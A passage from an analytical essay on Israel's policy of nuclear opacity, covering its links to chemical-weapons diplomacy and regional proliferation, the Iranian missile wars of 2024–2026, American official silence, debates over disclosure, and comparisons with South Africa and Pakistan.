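Qatar was blunter at a March 2025 meeting of the IAEA's board, where its ambassador called for stronger international efforts to bring all Israeli nuclear facilities under safeguards and Israel into the NPT as a non-nuclear state. Qatar was then mediating between Israel and Hamas over Gaza. Arab News' *How long can Israel’s policy of deliberate nuclear ambiguity hold?* (2025) quotes Dan Smith, the director of SIPRI, who said the call came "out of a clear blue sky" and thought it was a serious attempt to bring the arsenal into the Gaza talks. There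 is no sign that Israel gave anything up in response.

Staying outside the NPT has also restricted Israel's access to civilian reactors. Since 1992 the main exporting countries have refused to sell reactors to states that do not accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, and Israel has no nuclear power stations. India, also outside the treaty, won an exemption in 2008, ten years after it declared its weapons. Declaring them may have helped, but India also had a huge market and an American government eager for its friendship.

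### The link to chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making or keeping such weapons, opened for signature in January 1993. Israel signed but has not ratified it. Egypt, Syria, Iraq and Libya refused to sign, in line with an Arab League position that Israel should first join the NPT. Other Arab governments signed anyway. The Egyptian scholar Saif (2014) writes that Egypt will not join even a regional ban on chemical weapons until Israel renounces its nuclear ones.

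If these governments meant what they said, Israel's nuclear arsenal harmed its security as well as its reputation, because hostile neighbours kept nerve gas that they might otherwise have destroyed. Saddam Hussein did treat his gas as a substitute for a nuclear bomb. But Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, Iraq in 2009 and Syria in 2013, all without any Israeli concession, once other concerns became more pressing. Syria joined after the United States threatened to bomb it for gassing civilians near Damascus.

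Egypt's adherence to its position for more than thirty years is the best evidence that the link is sincere, though the link could also be a convenient excuse for staying out. Israel could test this by ratifying the convention, which would not require it to say anything about nuclear weapons. Syria's accession brought calls for Israel to ratify, as INSS's *Israel's Nuclear Ambiguity, Arms Control Policy, and Iran* recounts, but Israel has not done so.

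### Did the arsenal encourage other weapons programmes?

The Israeli political scientist Zeev Maoz made the broadest case against the arsenal in a 2003 article, "The Mixed Blessing of Israel's Nuclear Policy". He argued that the arsenal had failed to deter Arab attacks and had spurred Israel's rivals to seek unconventional weapons, and he proposed giving it up as part of a regional zone. Louis René Beres, an American political scientist, replied in The Jewish Press (2004) that Maoz had ignored Arab calls for Israel's annihilation and the record of Arab and Iranian treaty violations. He wrote that Iran had been seeking nuclear weapons while a member of the NPT. The two continued the argument in an exchange of letters in an academic journal (Beres and Maoz 2004, in *Correspondence*).

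Evron gives Maoz some support on deterrence, concluding that the arsenal has not influenced Arab military policy towards Israel, except in Iraq. BASIC, a British research group, notes that Arab states talked openly of destroying Israel before 1967 and mostly stopped afterwards, but says it is conjecture to attribute the change to nuclear weapons. That seems right, since the 1973 war reveals so little about Arab fears of the bomb.

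Defenders of Israel's policy say its silence slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Raz argues that Arab leaders who did not want the expense and danger of a nuclear programme could resist pressure at home to start one as long as Israel had not announced its own, and that an announcement would have strengthened their opponents. An Egyptian analyst quoted by Arab News said that his country would not be "dragged into an arms race with Israel in any way".

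Maoz compares the Middle East as it is with one in which Israel has no bomb, while defenders of opacity compare it with one in which Israel has declared its bomb. Both could be right, because the arsenal may have encouraged rival programmes and declaring it might have encouraged more.

Iraq fits Maoz's argument best. Saddam wanted a bomb partly to offset Israel's, and the unofficial status of Israel's arsenal did not restrain him. The attack on Osirak may also have made him more determined, since Iraq went on to build a much larger secret programme based on enriching uranium.

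**Libya** sought nuclear weapons on and off from about 1970 and bought equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Israel's bomb gave Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, a ready justification. But he also wanted prestige and protection against the United States, and he abandoned the programme in 2003 even though Israel kept its weapons.

In 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building under construction in Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. Syria's leaders never admitted to the project, and there is little direct evidence of their reasons. A natural guess is that they wanted to match the arsenal of Israel, their most powerful enemy.

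**Iran's** early nuclear programme fits Maoz's argument least well. It began under the shah, who was on good terms with Israel. Iran's rulers' interest in weapons revived in the 1980s, during a war in which Iraq attacked Iranian troops with gas. Israel's arsenal became a more plausible motive later, as the two countries grew more hostile, though Iran denies ever having wanted a bomb.

All four programmes went ahead while Israel stayed silent, which is a problem for defenders of the policy. They can reply that silence helps only governments that would rather not build a bomb, and that Egypt was the most important of these. Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981 and has not built nuclear weapons, although it had fought several wars with Israel, its nuclear-armed neighbour.

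Egypt had other good reasons for restraint, including its peace treaty with Israel, American aid and the cost of a programme that Israel might have bombed. The reported reaction in Cairo to the 1976 stories about Dayan's wartime proposal suggests that publicity mattered. Yet Vanunu revealed far more ten years later, and Egypt still did not build a bomb. An official Israeli announcement might have put more pressure on Cairo than a leak, but Israel has never made one, so the size of any difference is unknown.

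Raz adds that silence lets Israel present itself as an opponent of a regional arms race, which makes it easier for Israel to attack other countries' nuclear programmes. That argument may well be useful with friendly governments, but it did not persuade the Security Council, which responded to the 1981 Osirak raid by asking for inspections in Israel.

### What secrecy costs Israelis

In 1963 the Israeli philosopher Yeshayahu Leibowitz warned that the government was using military censorship to keep its nuclear plans from its citizens, and that this would undermine democracy. People with inside knowledge of the programme still have reason to be afraid. Vanunu left prison in 2004, and more than twenty years later he was still barred from leaving the country or speaking to foreigners. "Israelis are scared," Ahron Bregman, a former Israeli soldier who teaches war studies in London, told *Arab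 News*.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which runs Dimona, has worked since the 1950s without a law of its own. The prime minister controls it, and the Knesset has never publicly defined what the commission may do or who should oversee it. Cohen argued for such a law in 2009 in INSS's *Nuclear Legislation for Israel*. The Knesset passed a similar law in 2002 for another secretive body, the Shin Bet internal security service, setting out its powers without publishing its operations.

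Outside oversight matters more as the Dimona reactor ages. It has been running since the early 1960s, no international inspectors visit it, and no independent regulator publishes findings on its safety. In 2016 *Haaretz* reported that ultrasound tests had found 1,537 defects in the reactor's aluminium core. This does not prove the reactor is dangerous, since the scientists who found the defects were monitoring them, but Israelis who live nearby have to rely on the commission's own assurances that it is safe.

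Very little of this follows from refusing to confirm a bomb. Israel has admitted since 1960 that the reactor exists, so an independent regulator could report on its condition without mentioning weapons. In INSS's *The Routinization of Nuclear Ambiguity*, Raz wants to keep the policy but thinks "nuclear bureaucrats" have extended it from facts about the arsenal to almost any discussion of the subject.

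### Cohen's proposal and the replies

Cohen would go further, but gradually. He proposes first relaxing the censorship of press reports while officials continue to say nothing. "It's not a binary change," he told *The Forward*, "it is movement on spectrum." In the last step, Israel would officially acknowledge its weapons, after consulting the United States.

Cohen described that last stage in *Israel’s Nuclear Opacity/Exemption*, his written evidence to Britain's House of Lords. Israel would explain why it built the weapons and how it thinks about using them, and would make some public commitment to restraint. Friendly governments would press it to do so, while making clear that they did not consider its nuclear deterrent illegitimate. Cohen thinks Israel's silence gives it an excuse to avoid arms control talks, and that Western governments look foolish, or guilty of a double standard, when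 they pretend not to know about the arsenal.

Israeli critics reply that an announcement might force Egypt and Saudi Arabia to respond, make it harder for Washington to oppose other countries' weapons, and look like approval of a regional arms race. The INSS article on arms control and Iran argues that an undeclared Israel is better for stability than a declared one "that could not be ignored". Many officials also fear that each answer about the arsenal would lead to another question and finally to a demand that Israel give it up.

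That fear is reasonable, because Egypt and its allies already make the demand. An acknowledgement would not satisfy them, and it would not get Israel into the NPT as a nuclear power, because of the treaty's 1967 cut-off date. Cohen's hope that openness would lead to productive arms control therefore looks doubtful. He is more persuasive about Israel itself, where a law for the commission and looser censorship would bring much of the benefit he wants without any announcement. An Israeli government could also reverse these reforms if they went badly, but it could not take back an official acknowledgement.

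Few Israelis are asking for either. Cohen himself wrote in 2009 that no other national security policy had as much public support, and he told *The Forward* that the public "prefers not to think about it".

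## Iran and the wars of 2024 to 2026

Iran first attacked Israel from its own territory in April 2024. For decades before that, it had left most of the fighting to armed groups it supported, such as Hezbollah in Lebanon. By the summer of 2026 it had fired about 1,500 ballistic missiles at Israel, roughly 35 times as many as Saddam Hussein fired in 1991. It had also said that it aimed at Dimona.

### The missile attacks

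| Date | What happened first | What Iran fired at Israel | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 April 2024 | Israel bombed an Iranian consular building in Damascus | About 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles | None |
| 1 October 2024 | Israel killed leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah | About 180 ballistic missiles | 1 |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and commanders | About 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones | About 30 |
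| 28 February – 8 April 2026 | The United States and Israel attacked Iran | About 650 ballistic missiles | 24 |
| 7–8 June 2026 | Israel bombed the southern suburbs of Beirut | Several waves of missiles | None reported at first |

Each round followed an Israeli attack on Iran or its allies, though Israel regards those attacks as answers to the groups that Iran arms.

Iran seems to have designed the April 2024 attack to end quickly. The drones took hours to arrive, and before most of the missiles landed, Iran's mission to the United Nations announced that "the matter can be deemed concluded". Israel and its partners shot down nearly everything. In October Iran used only ballistic missiles, which arrive within minutes, and about thirty of them landed inside the Nevatim air base in the Negev. Israel responded on 26 October with air strikes on about twenty sites.

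Iran had much more at stake in 2026. On the first day of the war the attackers killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and President Trump called on Iranians to take over their government. Iran fired at Israel, at American bases and at several Gulf states. More than half of the missiles it fired at Israel carried cluster warheads, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The deadliest missile hit a shelter in Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem, on 1 March and killed nine people. Iran fired about 90 missiles at Israel on the first day, but later in the war it fired only 10 to 15 a day. American and Israeli aircraft had destroyed many of its launchers, though Iran may also have been saving missiles.

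The ceasefire of 8 April did not hold for long. On 7 June Iran fired missiles at Israel for the first time since the ceasefire, according to Scripps News' *Israel says Iran launched missiles at it in the first such bombardment* (2026). Israel bombed Iran within hours, and Iran fired again before announcing a halt on 8 June. Two days later the United States and Iran were exchanging strikes.

On 18 June the American and Iranian governments signed a memorandum on ending the war. It gave them 60 days to settle the future of Iran's nuclear programme and the sanctions on Iran, but the deadline passed on 17 August without a deal. In early December an Iranian naval commander described the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil, as still closed (Xinhua, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, 2026). The United States was blockading Iran and lost an F-16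 fighter near the strait on 4 December. The next day Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the situation "no war and no peace" and warned that it could get out of control at any moment (Stephen N R, *‘All negotiations with the US have ended up with war’*, 2026).

### The attack on Dimona

On 21 March 2026 Iranian missiles hit the towns of Dimona and Arad, injuring more than a hundred people. Iran said it had been aiming at the nuclear research centre, about eight miles from Dimona, in retaliation for an attack on its enrichment plant at Natanz. Iranian missiles had never before got through Israel's air defences so close to the centre, according to The Cipher Brief's *How Close the Iran War Came to a Nuclear Disaster*.

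Nobody outside Iran's command can say why Iran hit the town and not the reactor. It may have missed, although eight miles is a large error for a force that had put about thirty missiles inside Nevatim eighteen months earlier. An Israeli interceptor could have knocked a missile off course. Iran could also have chosen to hit the town while naming the reactor as its target, which would have demonstrated its reach without spreading radioactive material.

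Whichever of these explanations is correct, Israel's arsenal did not stop Iran from attacking the area around the plant believed to have produced it, or from announcing that the plant was the target. In 1966, when Israel had no nuclear weapon, Yitzhak Rabin worried that Dimona was an ideal target for a limited attack. Sixty years later, Israel had perhaps 90 warheads, and an enemy could still treat the plant as a suitable target for retaliation.

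### What Iranian officials say about the arsenal

Iranian leaders have for years talked about Israel's nuclear weapons as a fact. In a December 2001 sermon, former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani imagined that the Islamic world might one day have weapons "like those that Israel possesses now". He reasoned that one bomb would destroy Israel, while a nuclear attack on the much larger Islamic world would only damage it. In August 2018 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu warned in a speech at Dimona that anyone who threatened to destroy Israel put himself in similar danger. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that Netanyahu was threatening Iran while "standing next to an actual nuclear weapons factory".

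Other Iranian officials have treated Israel's nuclear weapons as a military problem. In April 2024, a few days after Iran's first attack on Israel, the general in charge of protecting Iran's nuclear sites said that if Israel struck them, Iran would strike Israel's nuclear sites. In March 2026 Iran claimed to be doing so. During the war of June 2025 Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, said on state television that Pakistan had promised to attack Israel with nuclear weapons if Israel used them against Iran. Pakistan denied it. Rezaei is now secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council.

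Rezaei's claim is the most informative of these. He would have had little reason to invent or exaggerate a Pakistani promise unless he thought that some Iranians were worried about an Israeli nuclear strike, or that the promise might deter Israel. So Iranian leaders probably do not put *q*, the chance that Israel would use the bomb, at zero in every situation. But all these men were speaking in public, where officials seldom admit to fear. Historians have nothing comparable to the recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings for Iran, so the best evidence of what its leaders expected is what they did.

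### Which attacks the arsenal could have deterred

Before 2024, Iran more likely held back from a missile attack because it feared Israel's air force and the United States, and because Hezbollah could threaten Israel on its behalf, than because it feared nuclear retaliation. Israel's nuclear arsenal did not change noticeably between 2023 and 2024, so if fear of it had been the main thing preventing an attack, Iran should not have attacked in 2024. Israel badly weakened Hezbollah in the autumn of that year.

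There is also little sign that Iran was exploiting Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons. During its 2026 war with Israel, Iran also fired at American bases, and thirty members of Congress wrote that its strikes had targeted British bases in Cyprus. The United States and Britain have openly had nuclear weapons for more than seventy years, and both publish a good deal about when they might use them. The comparison is imperfect because a base abroad matters less to a government than its own cities, but it suggests that Iran expected no nuclear reply to conventional missiles from any nuclear power, declared or not.

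That expectation was reasonable. In the 1960s, planners listed "devastating" air attacks on cities among Israel's possible reasons for using the bomb. The missiles of 2026 killed 24 people in forty days, 20 in Israel and four in the West Bank. The attacks did not endanger the state, and Israel had effective conventional ways to respond.

Israel's arsenal may have deterred something worse, but the evidence is weak. Iran is not known to have fired chemical or biological warheads at Israel, even after the killing of its supreme leader, when it might have felt it had little left to lose. It may have feared a nuclear response. But Iran also belongs to the treaty banning chemical weapons, its soldiers suffered from Iraqi gas, and nobody has produced evidence that it had such warheads ready. Iraq had the warheads in 1991 and chose not to use them, whereas Iran may not have had that choice. Deterrence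 is even less necessary to explain why Iran did not invade, because Iraq and either Jordan or Syria lie between the two countries.

Iran's attacks also differ from those of 1973 because they were retaliation. Egypt and Syria started the 1973 war, whereas Israel, alone or with the United States, attacked first in June 2025 and February 2026. To prevent the missile attacks, Israel would have had to persuade Iran to accept heavy bombing without hitting back. A threat meant to achieve that is closer to compellence than to deterrence, because the target has to submit publicly. It is also hard to believe, because the side making it could avoid the retaliation by not attacking.

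### American silence during the war

The war made Israel's nuclear threshold a practical matter for Washington, whose forces were fighting beside Israel's. In March 2026 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, publicly warned that Israel might consider using nuclear weapons if the war escalated, and suggested that the United States "declare victory and get out". Trump answered, "Israel would never do that." TRT World's *Nuclear brink* suggests that this was perhaps the first time a senior American official had openly acknowledged the weapons, but Robert Gates had come at least as close under oath in 2006.

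On 24 March Joaquin Castro, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, whether Israel had nuclear weapons. DiNanno said he was not prepared to comment and referred Castro to the Israelis. When Castro asked whether that meant he didn't know, DiNanno replied, "I can't comment on that, sir." *The Cipher Brief* attributes such answers to a classified directive that has bound American officials for decades.

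Some officials were less relaxed in private than Trump was in public. They told *The Washington Post* that the administration had recently discussed what might lead Israel to use nuclear weapons, and that the threshold might be lower than Washington had thought. *Some House Democrats press Trump to break silence on Israel’s nuclear arsenal*, the story as carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes one official who spoke of "a low boil of unease". The officials were particularly concerned about a barrage that overwhelmed Israel's air defences and killed an unusually large number of civilians.

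Opacity thus leaves an ally guessing as well as an enemy. This uncertainty may give Israel the kind of leverage over American supplies that William Quandt described for 1973, though no evidence yet links the officials' worry to any particular decision.

On 4 May, Castro and 29 other House Democrats sent Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, a letter containing eleven questions (Office of Rep. Joaquin Castro, 2026). They asked what weapons and launchers Israel has, whether Dimona makes plutonium, whether Israel had told American officials its "red lines" for nuclear use, and whether it had promised not to use nuclear weapons in the war. They also asked who had forbidden DiNanno to answer. They offered to pass legislation if disclosure caused trouble under American non-proliferation law, although the Symington and Glenn amendments do not penalise a mere admission.

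Even these lawmakers worded their letter carefully. They wrote that the public record "strongly and consistently" supported the conclusion that Israel has nuclear weapons, but elsewhere referred to weapons that Israel "may possess" and to its "potential" programme. Avner Cohen nevertheless told the *Post* that people "did not dare" to do this before.

The State Department replied on 1 June that its longstanding policy, under presidents of both parties, was not to comment publicly on "specific platforms and postures", and it too referred the questions to Israel. Castro called the response bizarre. Two days later he put the question to Rubio in an open hearing. "I think most of the world assesses that they do," Rubio said. He added that Israel had never acknowledged the weapons and that the United States, as "a feature of our foreign policy", did not discuss them in that way either. He thought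 Castro's request was fair and offered a fuller answer in a classified setting.

Netanyahu also alluded to the nuclear program in a speech on 14 July, when he mentioned a "textile factory" meeting with the head of the Atomic Energy Commission. The phrase refers to the old cover story for Dimona. Egypt Independent's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026), a CNN article, describes it as a popular way for Israeli officials to hint at the subject. Raz cites a 2001 newspaper report that Netanyahu had urged Ariel Sharon, then prime minister, to end the secrecy if Iran came close to a nuclear capability.

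### Why none of this was an acknowledgement

An acknowledgement is an official public statement that a capability exists, made by its owner or by another government that knows of it. Sacks's warning comes closest, because talking about Israel using nuclear weapons implies that it has them, and he worked for a government that certainly knows. But his job had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and he was warning about the war rather than announcing an American assessment. Trump's answer also seems to assume that the weapons exist, though someone could give the same answer about a country that had none.

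Rubio, unlike Sacks, had the authority to state the American government's view, but he only reported what other people believe and explained why he would not give that view. Netanyahu's joke conveyed even less, because the textile factory story concealed a reactor that Israel has long admitted to having.

Governments also behaved as though nothing official had happened. In November, five months after the hearing, a State Department spokesman told CNN again that the department does not comment on platforms and postures. Since Rubio's remark, any diplomat can quote an American secretary of state as saying that most of the world believes the arsenal exists, so it is very nearly common knowledge that others believe it. Yet governments have kept their official silence, as they did after the disclosures of the 1970s and 1980s.

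Political support for that silence has weakened. Forty Senate Democrats, a record, voted in April to block weapons transfers to Israel, and a Pew survey found that 80% of Democrats viewed Israel unfavourably, up from 53% in 2022. In early November Trump said the United States might end nearly $4 billion a year in military aid because Israel no longer needed it. Protecting its supply of American arms was one of Israel's main reasons for staying silent after 1969. If the aid stopped, Israel would have less to lose by ending its silence, though it would still want American aircraft, interceptors and diplomatic support.

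### Beres's case for selective disclosure

In *Creating Israel's National Security Strategy*, published by the BESA Center on 29 June 2026, Louis René Beres argues that the missile attacks show Israel's silence has become dangerous. He had defended the arsenal against Zeev Maoz in 2004. A recent law requires each new Israeli government to write a national security strategy within 150 days, and Beres wants the next one to begin a gradual move to "selective nuclear disclosure".

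Beres argues that an enemy may believe Israel has nuclear weapons and still doubt that it would ever use them, especially if the enemy thinks of them as weapons for destroying whole cities. He therefore recommends that Israel release some information about how it protects and disperses its forces, what it would target and how powerful its warheads are. He says Israel should also let enemies know that it has smaller weapons fit for use in a war, that it could move step by step from a conventional response to a nuclear one, and that missile defences would not make it less likely to retaliate. He thinks this would help deter large conventional attacks as well as nuclear ones.

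He is right that the problem is *q* and not *p*, but *q* would be hard to raise enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government under attack values hitting back at 20 and puts the loss from a nuclear strike at 1,000. Israel would have to convince it that the chance of a nuclear reply was above 2%, twenty times the 0.1% used earlier for a few rockets at an airbase. It would have to do this after absorbing some 1,500 ballistic missiles without a nuclear reply.

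Smaller warheads may not help much either. They make a nuclear response more believable, but they also reduce the damage an enemy expects. If a small warhead makes use ten times as likely and the loss a tenth as large, the expected loss is unchanged. Beres writes that deterrence could become stronger as the weapons seem less destructive, but this holds only if the probability of use, *q*, rises proportionally faster than the loss, *L*, falls. Iran's government had already lost its supreme leader and was under daily bombardment, so a limited nuclear strike might not have seemed so different from what it was suffering.

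Events in March were a rough test of a milder kind of disclosure. Sacks had publicly warned that Israel might use nuclear weapons, and Iran kept firing until the ceasefire in April. It was a poor test because Trump contradicted him and Israel said nothing, but the result does not support Beres's argument. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, told *TRT World* that a nuclear threat would not be credible in this war, and that such threats have generally failed to coerce states without nuclear weapons.

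A stricter version of open deterrence shows the risk of promising too much. Raz quotes Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, who proposed in 2005 that Israel treat any missile launched westward from Iran as an attack on itself and automatically destroy Tehran and other cities, without waiting to see where the missile landed or what it carried. Pedatzur doubted that Iran would ever accept such losses. If Israel had adopted his rule and Iran had still attacked in April 2024, Israel would have had to kill millions of people in response to an attack in which missile fragments badly wounded one girl, or show that its most solemn threat was empty. Beres proposes nothing so rigid, but any published threshold creates some of the same difficulty, because an enemy learns which attacks fall below it and the state that published it loses credibility if it does not respond to those above it.

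### Raz's case for silence

Adam Raz argued in 2011 that Israel should keep silent even if Iran built a bomb. He expected open deterrence to lead to an unstable contest, because Israel is so small that it could hardly survive a first strike and might feel compelled to launch as soon as it received a warning. He also feared that Israel would lose the freedom to use its stronger conventional forces, since every large operation might turn nuclear, and that enemies could then wear it down with small attacks. An Israeli announcement, he argued, would also let Iran complain of a double standard and ask for an end to sanctions. He thought that if Iran did get the bomb, Israel would do better to rely on American nuclear protection than to declare its own arsenal.

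The recent wars support his view that Israel cannot replace conventional strength with nuclear threats. Interceptors, shelters and attacks on launchers kept deaths low, and declaring a nuclear arsenal would not have replaced them.

The wars give less support to his claim that silence has kept nuclear weapons at the margins of Israel's conflicts, because Iran said it was attacking Dimona and American officials were discussing when Israel might use the bomb.

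Raz also thought silence made it easier for Israel to attack other countries' nuclear projects. Israel attacked Iran's in 2025 and 2026, with American help both times. But Trump had his own reasons for wanting Iran's programme destroyed, and it is hard to believe he would have refused to help if Israel had acknowledged weapons his officials already knew about.

Iran has no known nuclear weapon, so Raz's main scenario has still not happened. The attacks therefore don't show whether silence would be the better policy against a nuclear-armed Iran. Some of the dangers he described, such as the fear that a conventional war might turn nuclear, would come mainly from an Iranian bomb and would exist whether or not Israel had declared its own.

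### Would an announcement make others follow?

Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, told CNN that an Israeli announcement "may increase pressures on other countries in the region to follow suit", and warned of a runaway arms race. Beres rejects this because he thinks states arm themselves when they believe their survival requires it, and would not change course just because Israel confirmed what they already knew.

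Saudi Arabia's behaviour fits Beres's account fairly well, because its government has pressing reasons to think about nuclear weapons even without an Israeli announcement. In 2023 its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said that if Iran built a nuclear weapon, "we will have to get one". He did not make this depend on anything Israel might say. In September 2025 Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, and in 2026 Iran attacked Saudi Arabia with missiles and drones. A Saudi nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States is before Congress, and Castro's group objects that it would leave Saudi Arabia able to enrich uranium.

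But Kroenig said only that the pressure might increase, and an announcement could have the most effect in countries such as Egypt, where the threat from Iran matters least. The missile attacks are not evidence of how Egypt's leaders would respond to an announcement.

The wars have probably given Iran a stronger reason to build a bomb than any Israeli statement could. Two nuclear powers attacked it in February 2026 while it was negotiating with one of them. *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that on 5 December Iran's foreign minister suggested that the country's declared policy of not building nuclear weapons might change.

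## South Africa, Pakistan and Iraq in 2003

Israel has stayed silent about its nuclear weapons for more than half a century, but one country's experience could owe a lot to luck or to its friendship with the United States. South Africa and Pakistan also built bombs without announcing them. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 2003, but its enemies thought it might.

### South Africa's three steps

Other governments suspected South Africa of having a bomb before it could have built one. In the summer of 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert, and Moscow told Washington, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. Engineers had drilled two shafts about 200 metres deep to test a device without its uranium. South Africa did not produce any highly enriched uranium until the following January. It abandoned the site after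 international protests. President Carter mostly wanted to prevent a test, and did not mind if the South Africans lied about their plans. He wrote "Let them save face" on a memo quoted by the National Security Archive.

In October 1978 the government approved a strategy for the bombs it was about to build. Foreign Affairs' *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (1993) describes its three steps:

1. In normal times, South Africa would neither confirm nor deny that it could make nuclear weapons.
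2. If it faced a military threat, it would secretly tell leading Western governments, above all the United States, what it had.
3. If they still did not step in, it would announce the weapons or explode one underground.

South Africa finished its first bomb in 1979 and had six by 1989, each roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. It kept the nuclear and non-nuclear parts in separate vaults, much as Israel is thought to do.

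South African leaders feared an attack backed by the Soviet Union, which was supporting Cuban troops in Angola. Their handful of bombs could not deter a superpower, so they needed the United States to do it. As Rabinowitz explains in *Advance Warning*, they intended the bombs to make Washington intervene on South Africa's side. They would have secretly told American officials about the bombs, to warn them that a war in southern Africa might turn nuclear and that a public test might follow if they did nothing. Vipin Narang attributes the same idea to Israel in 1973, but the evidence for that is thin, whereas South Africa's leaders adopted it as policy.

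The plan depended on Washington choosing to help. American officials had worked hard to stop a test in 1977, and that may have encouraged the South Africans. But the officials had pressured South Africa, not its enemies, and they could have responded to a secret disclosure in the same way. Rabinowitz thinks a test might have pushed the United States further away. An American president who helped would also have had to explain to voters why he was rescuing the apartheid government.

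South Africa never got past the first step, because no army threatened to invade it. It came closest to the second step on 15 May 1981, when its foreign minister, Pik Botha, met President Reagan. The United States was holding up fuel for a nuclear power station at Koeberg because South Africa had not joined the NPT, and Botha wanted the fuel released. In a 2010 interview with Rabinowitz, he recalled Reagan asking whether South Africa was producing a bomb. "Mr President, we have the capacity to do so," he replied. He told Reagan that the Soviets probably suspected this, and asked him not to take the deterrent away. He also promised that South Africa would not test a bomb without telling Washington first. The next year the Reagan administration let French fuel go to Koeberg.

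Notes taken by South Africa's ambassador support part of this account. They record Botha arguing that joining the NPT would end speculation about the bomb and so deprive South Africa of a deterrent "of major psychological value". But the promise about testing does not appear in the American secretary of state's summary of the visit. Reagan already wanted better relations with South Africa and might have let the fuel through anyway.

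### Why South Africa disarmed and then confessed

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989. By then Cuba had agreed to withdraw 50,000 troops from Angola, and the Cold War was ending. Within months de Klerk decided to destroy the bombs. He told parliament on 24 March 1993 that he had done so because the deterrent had become superfluous and an obstacle to better foreign relations (*Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*). Many people suspected that white leaders also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress (ANC).

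South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs between July 1990 and July 1991, then joined the NPT as a country without nuclear weapons. It told nobody that it had ever had any. A committee of experts had advised de Klerk against publicity, and the treaty did not require countries to disclose weapons they had already dismantled.

This silence led foreign governments and newspapers to allege that South Africa was still hiding enriched uranium, and the ANC to demand to know what the programme had been. De Klerk's speech was "a bid to end international and domestic scrutiny", according to the CIA's *South Africa* (1993). He opened the old weapons facilities and their records to inspectors. He could also point to an independent auditor, a professor of nuclear physics, whose job had been to account for every gram of nuclear material. De Klerk denied that South Africa had ever carried out a secret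 test, so if the Vela satellite did detect a nuclear explosion in 1979, either he was wrong or the bomb belonged to another country.

It is hard to say whether South Africa's bombs deterred anyone. No foreign army invaded the country, but its conventional forces were the strongest in the region, and there is no sign that Cuba or the Soviet Union planned an invasion.

### Pakistan and the American certificate

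Pakistan faced a more immediate enemy and stricter conditions from its patron, the United States. In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler amendment, which allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Unlike the Symington and Glenn amendments, this law penalised possession itself. The United States was then sending weapons through Pakistan to guerrillas fighting Soviet troops in Afghanistan, which gave Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, a strong reason to sign the certificate. They kept signing it until 1989.

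Pakistan therefore had to make India fear that it had a bomb while leaving an American president able to say that it didn't. Israel had faced much the same problem in the early 1960s, when it wanted to worry Egypt without alarming the United States.

The best-known hint came during a crisis over Brasstacks, a huge Indian military exercise near the border. On 28 January 1987 the Indian journalist Kuldip Nayar visited Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant. Chari (2013) reconstructs the meeting in *Nuclear Signaling in South Asia*. Nayar says he provoked Khan by inventing an Indian official who thought Pakistan had "neither the men nor the materials" for a bomb. Khan answered that Pakistan had already made one and would use it if India ever left it no other choice.

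Khan's answer was too clear. The *Observer*, a British newspaper, published the interview on 1 March, and Pakistani officials made Khan call it "false and concocted". The Pakistani editor who had arranged the meeting lost his job. In Deccan Herald's *The Father of Pakistan’s Atomic Bomb*, Nayar guesses that Khan had permission to hint at a bomb but not to confirm it. An Indian newspaper later alleged that a senior general, Aslam Beg, had planned the whole episode. That may be true, since the army guarded Khan closely, but neither the president nor Beg's superior seems to have known about it.

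President Zia ul-Haq was more careful. He told *Time* magazine in March that Pakistan "has the capability to build the Bomb whenever it wishes", and added that it did not intend to. He thus warned India without claiming that Pakistan possessed a device, the only claim the American president had to deny.

### Did suspicion restrain India?

The Khan interview could not have done much to restrain India in 1987. Tension had peaked on 23 January, when the two governments agreed to talks, five days before Khan spoke. Nayar then spent five weeks looking for a buyer, and the newspaper story came out the day before the governments agreed to pull back all their troops. Chari found that Nayar had gone straight to the Indian embassy in Islamabad after the interview, so Indian officials probably heard of the threat within days, but they ignored it. India's army chief, General Krishnaswamy Sundarji, thought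 Pakistan was far from having a bomb it could deliver.

In the simple model, India's *p*, its belief that Pakistan had the bomb, was still fairly low. Khan later said that Pakistan had made a bomb as early as 1984, according to Dawn's *Pakistan has the bomb since 1984*. If so, Pakistan had a weapon that the head of India's army did not believe existed, and its silence was much closer to secrecy than to opacity.

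The spring of 1990 is a better case for deterrence. An uprising in Kashmir had brought India and Pakistan close to another war, and in May Bush sent Robert Gates, then his deputy national security adviser, to calm both governments. Press reports later claimed that Pakistan had readied nuclear weapons and that Gates had helped to avert a nuclear exchange. The Bush administration dismissed them as exaggerated, and the American ambassadors to both countries later said they had seen no evidence of nuclear preparations.

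Indian leaders took a Pakistani bomb more seriously in 1990 than in 1987, which probably made them more cautious. But American attachés who toured the Indian side of the border reported that the army was not preparing to invade, and if India had no plan to attack, a Pakistani bomb had little to prevent.

### The end of the certificate and the tests of 1998

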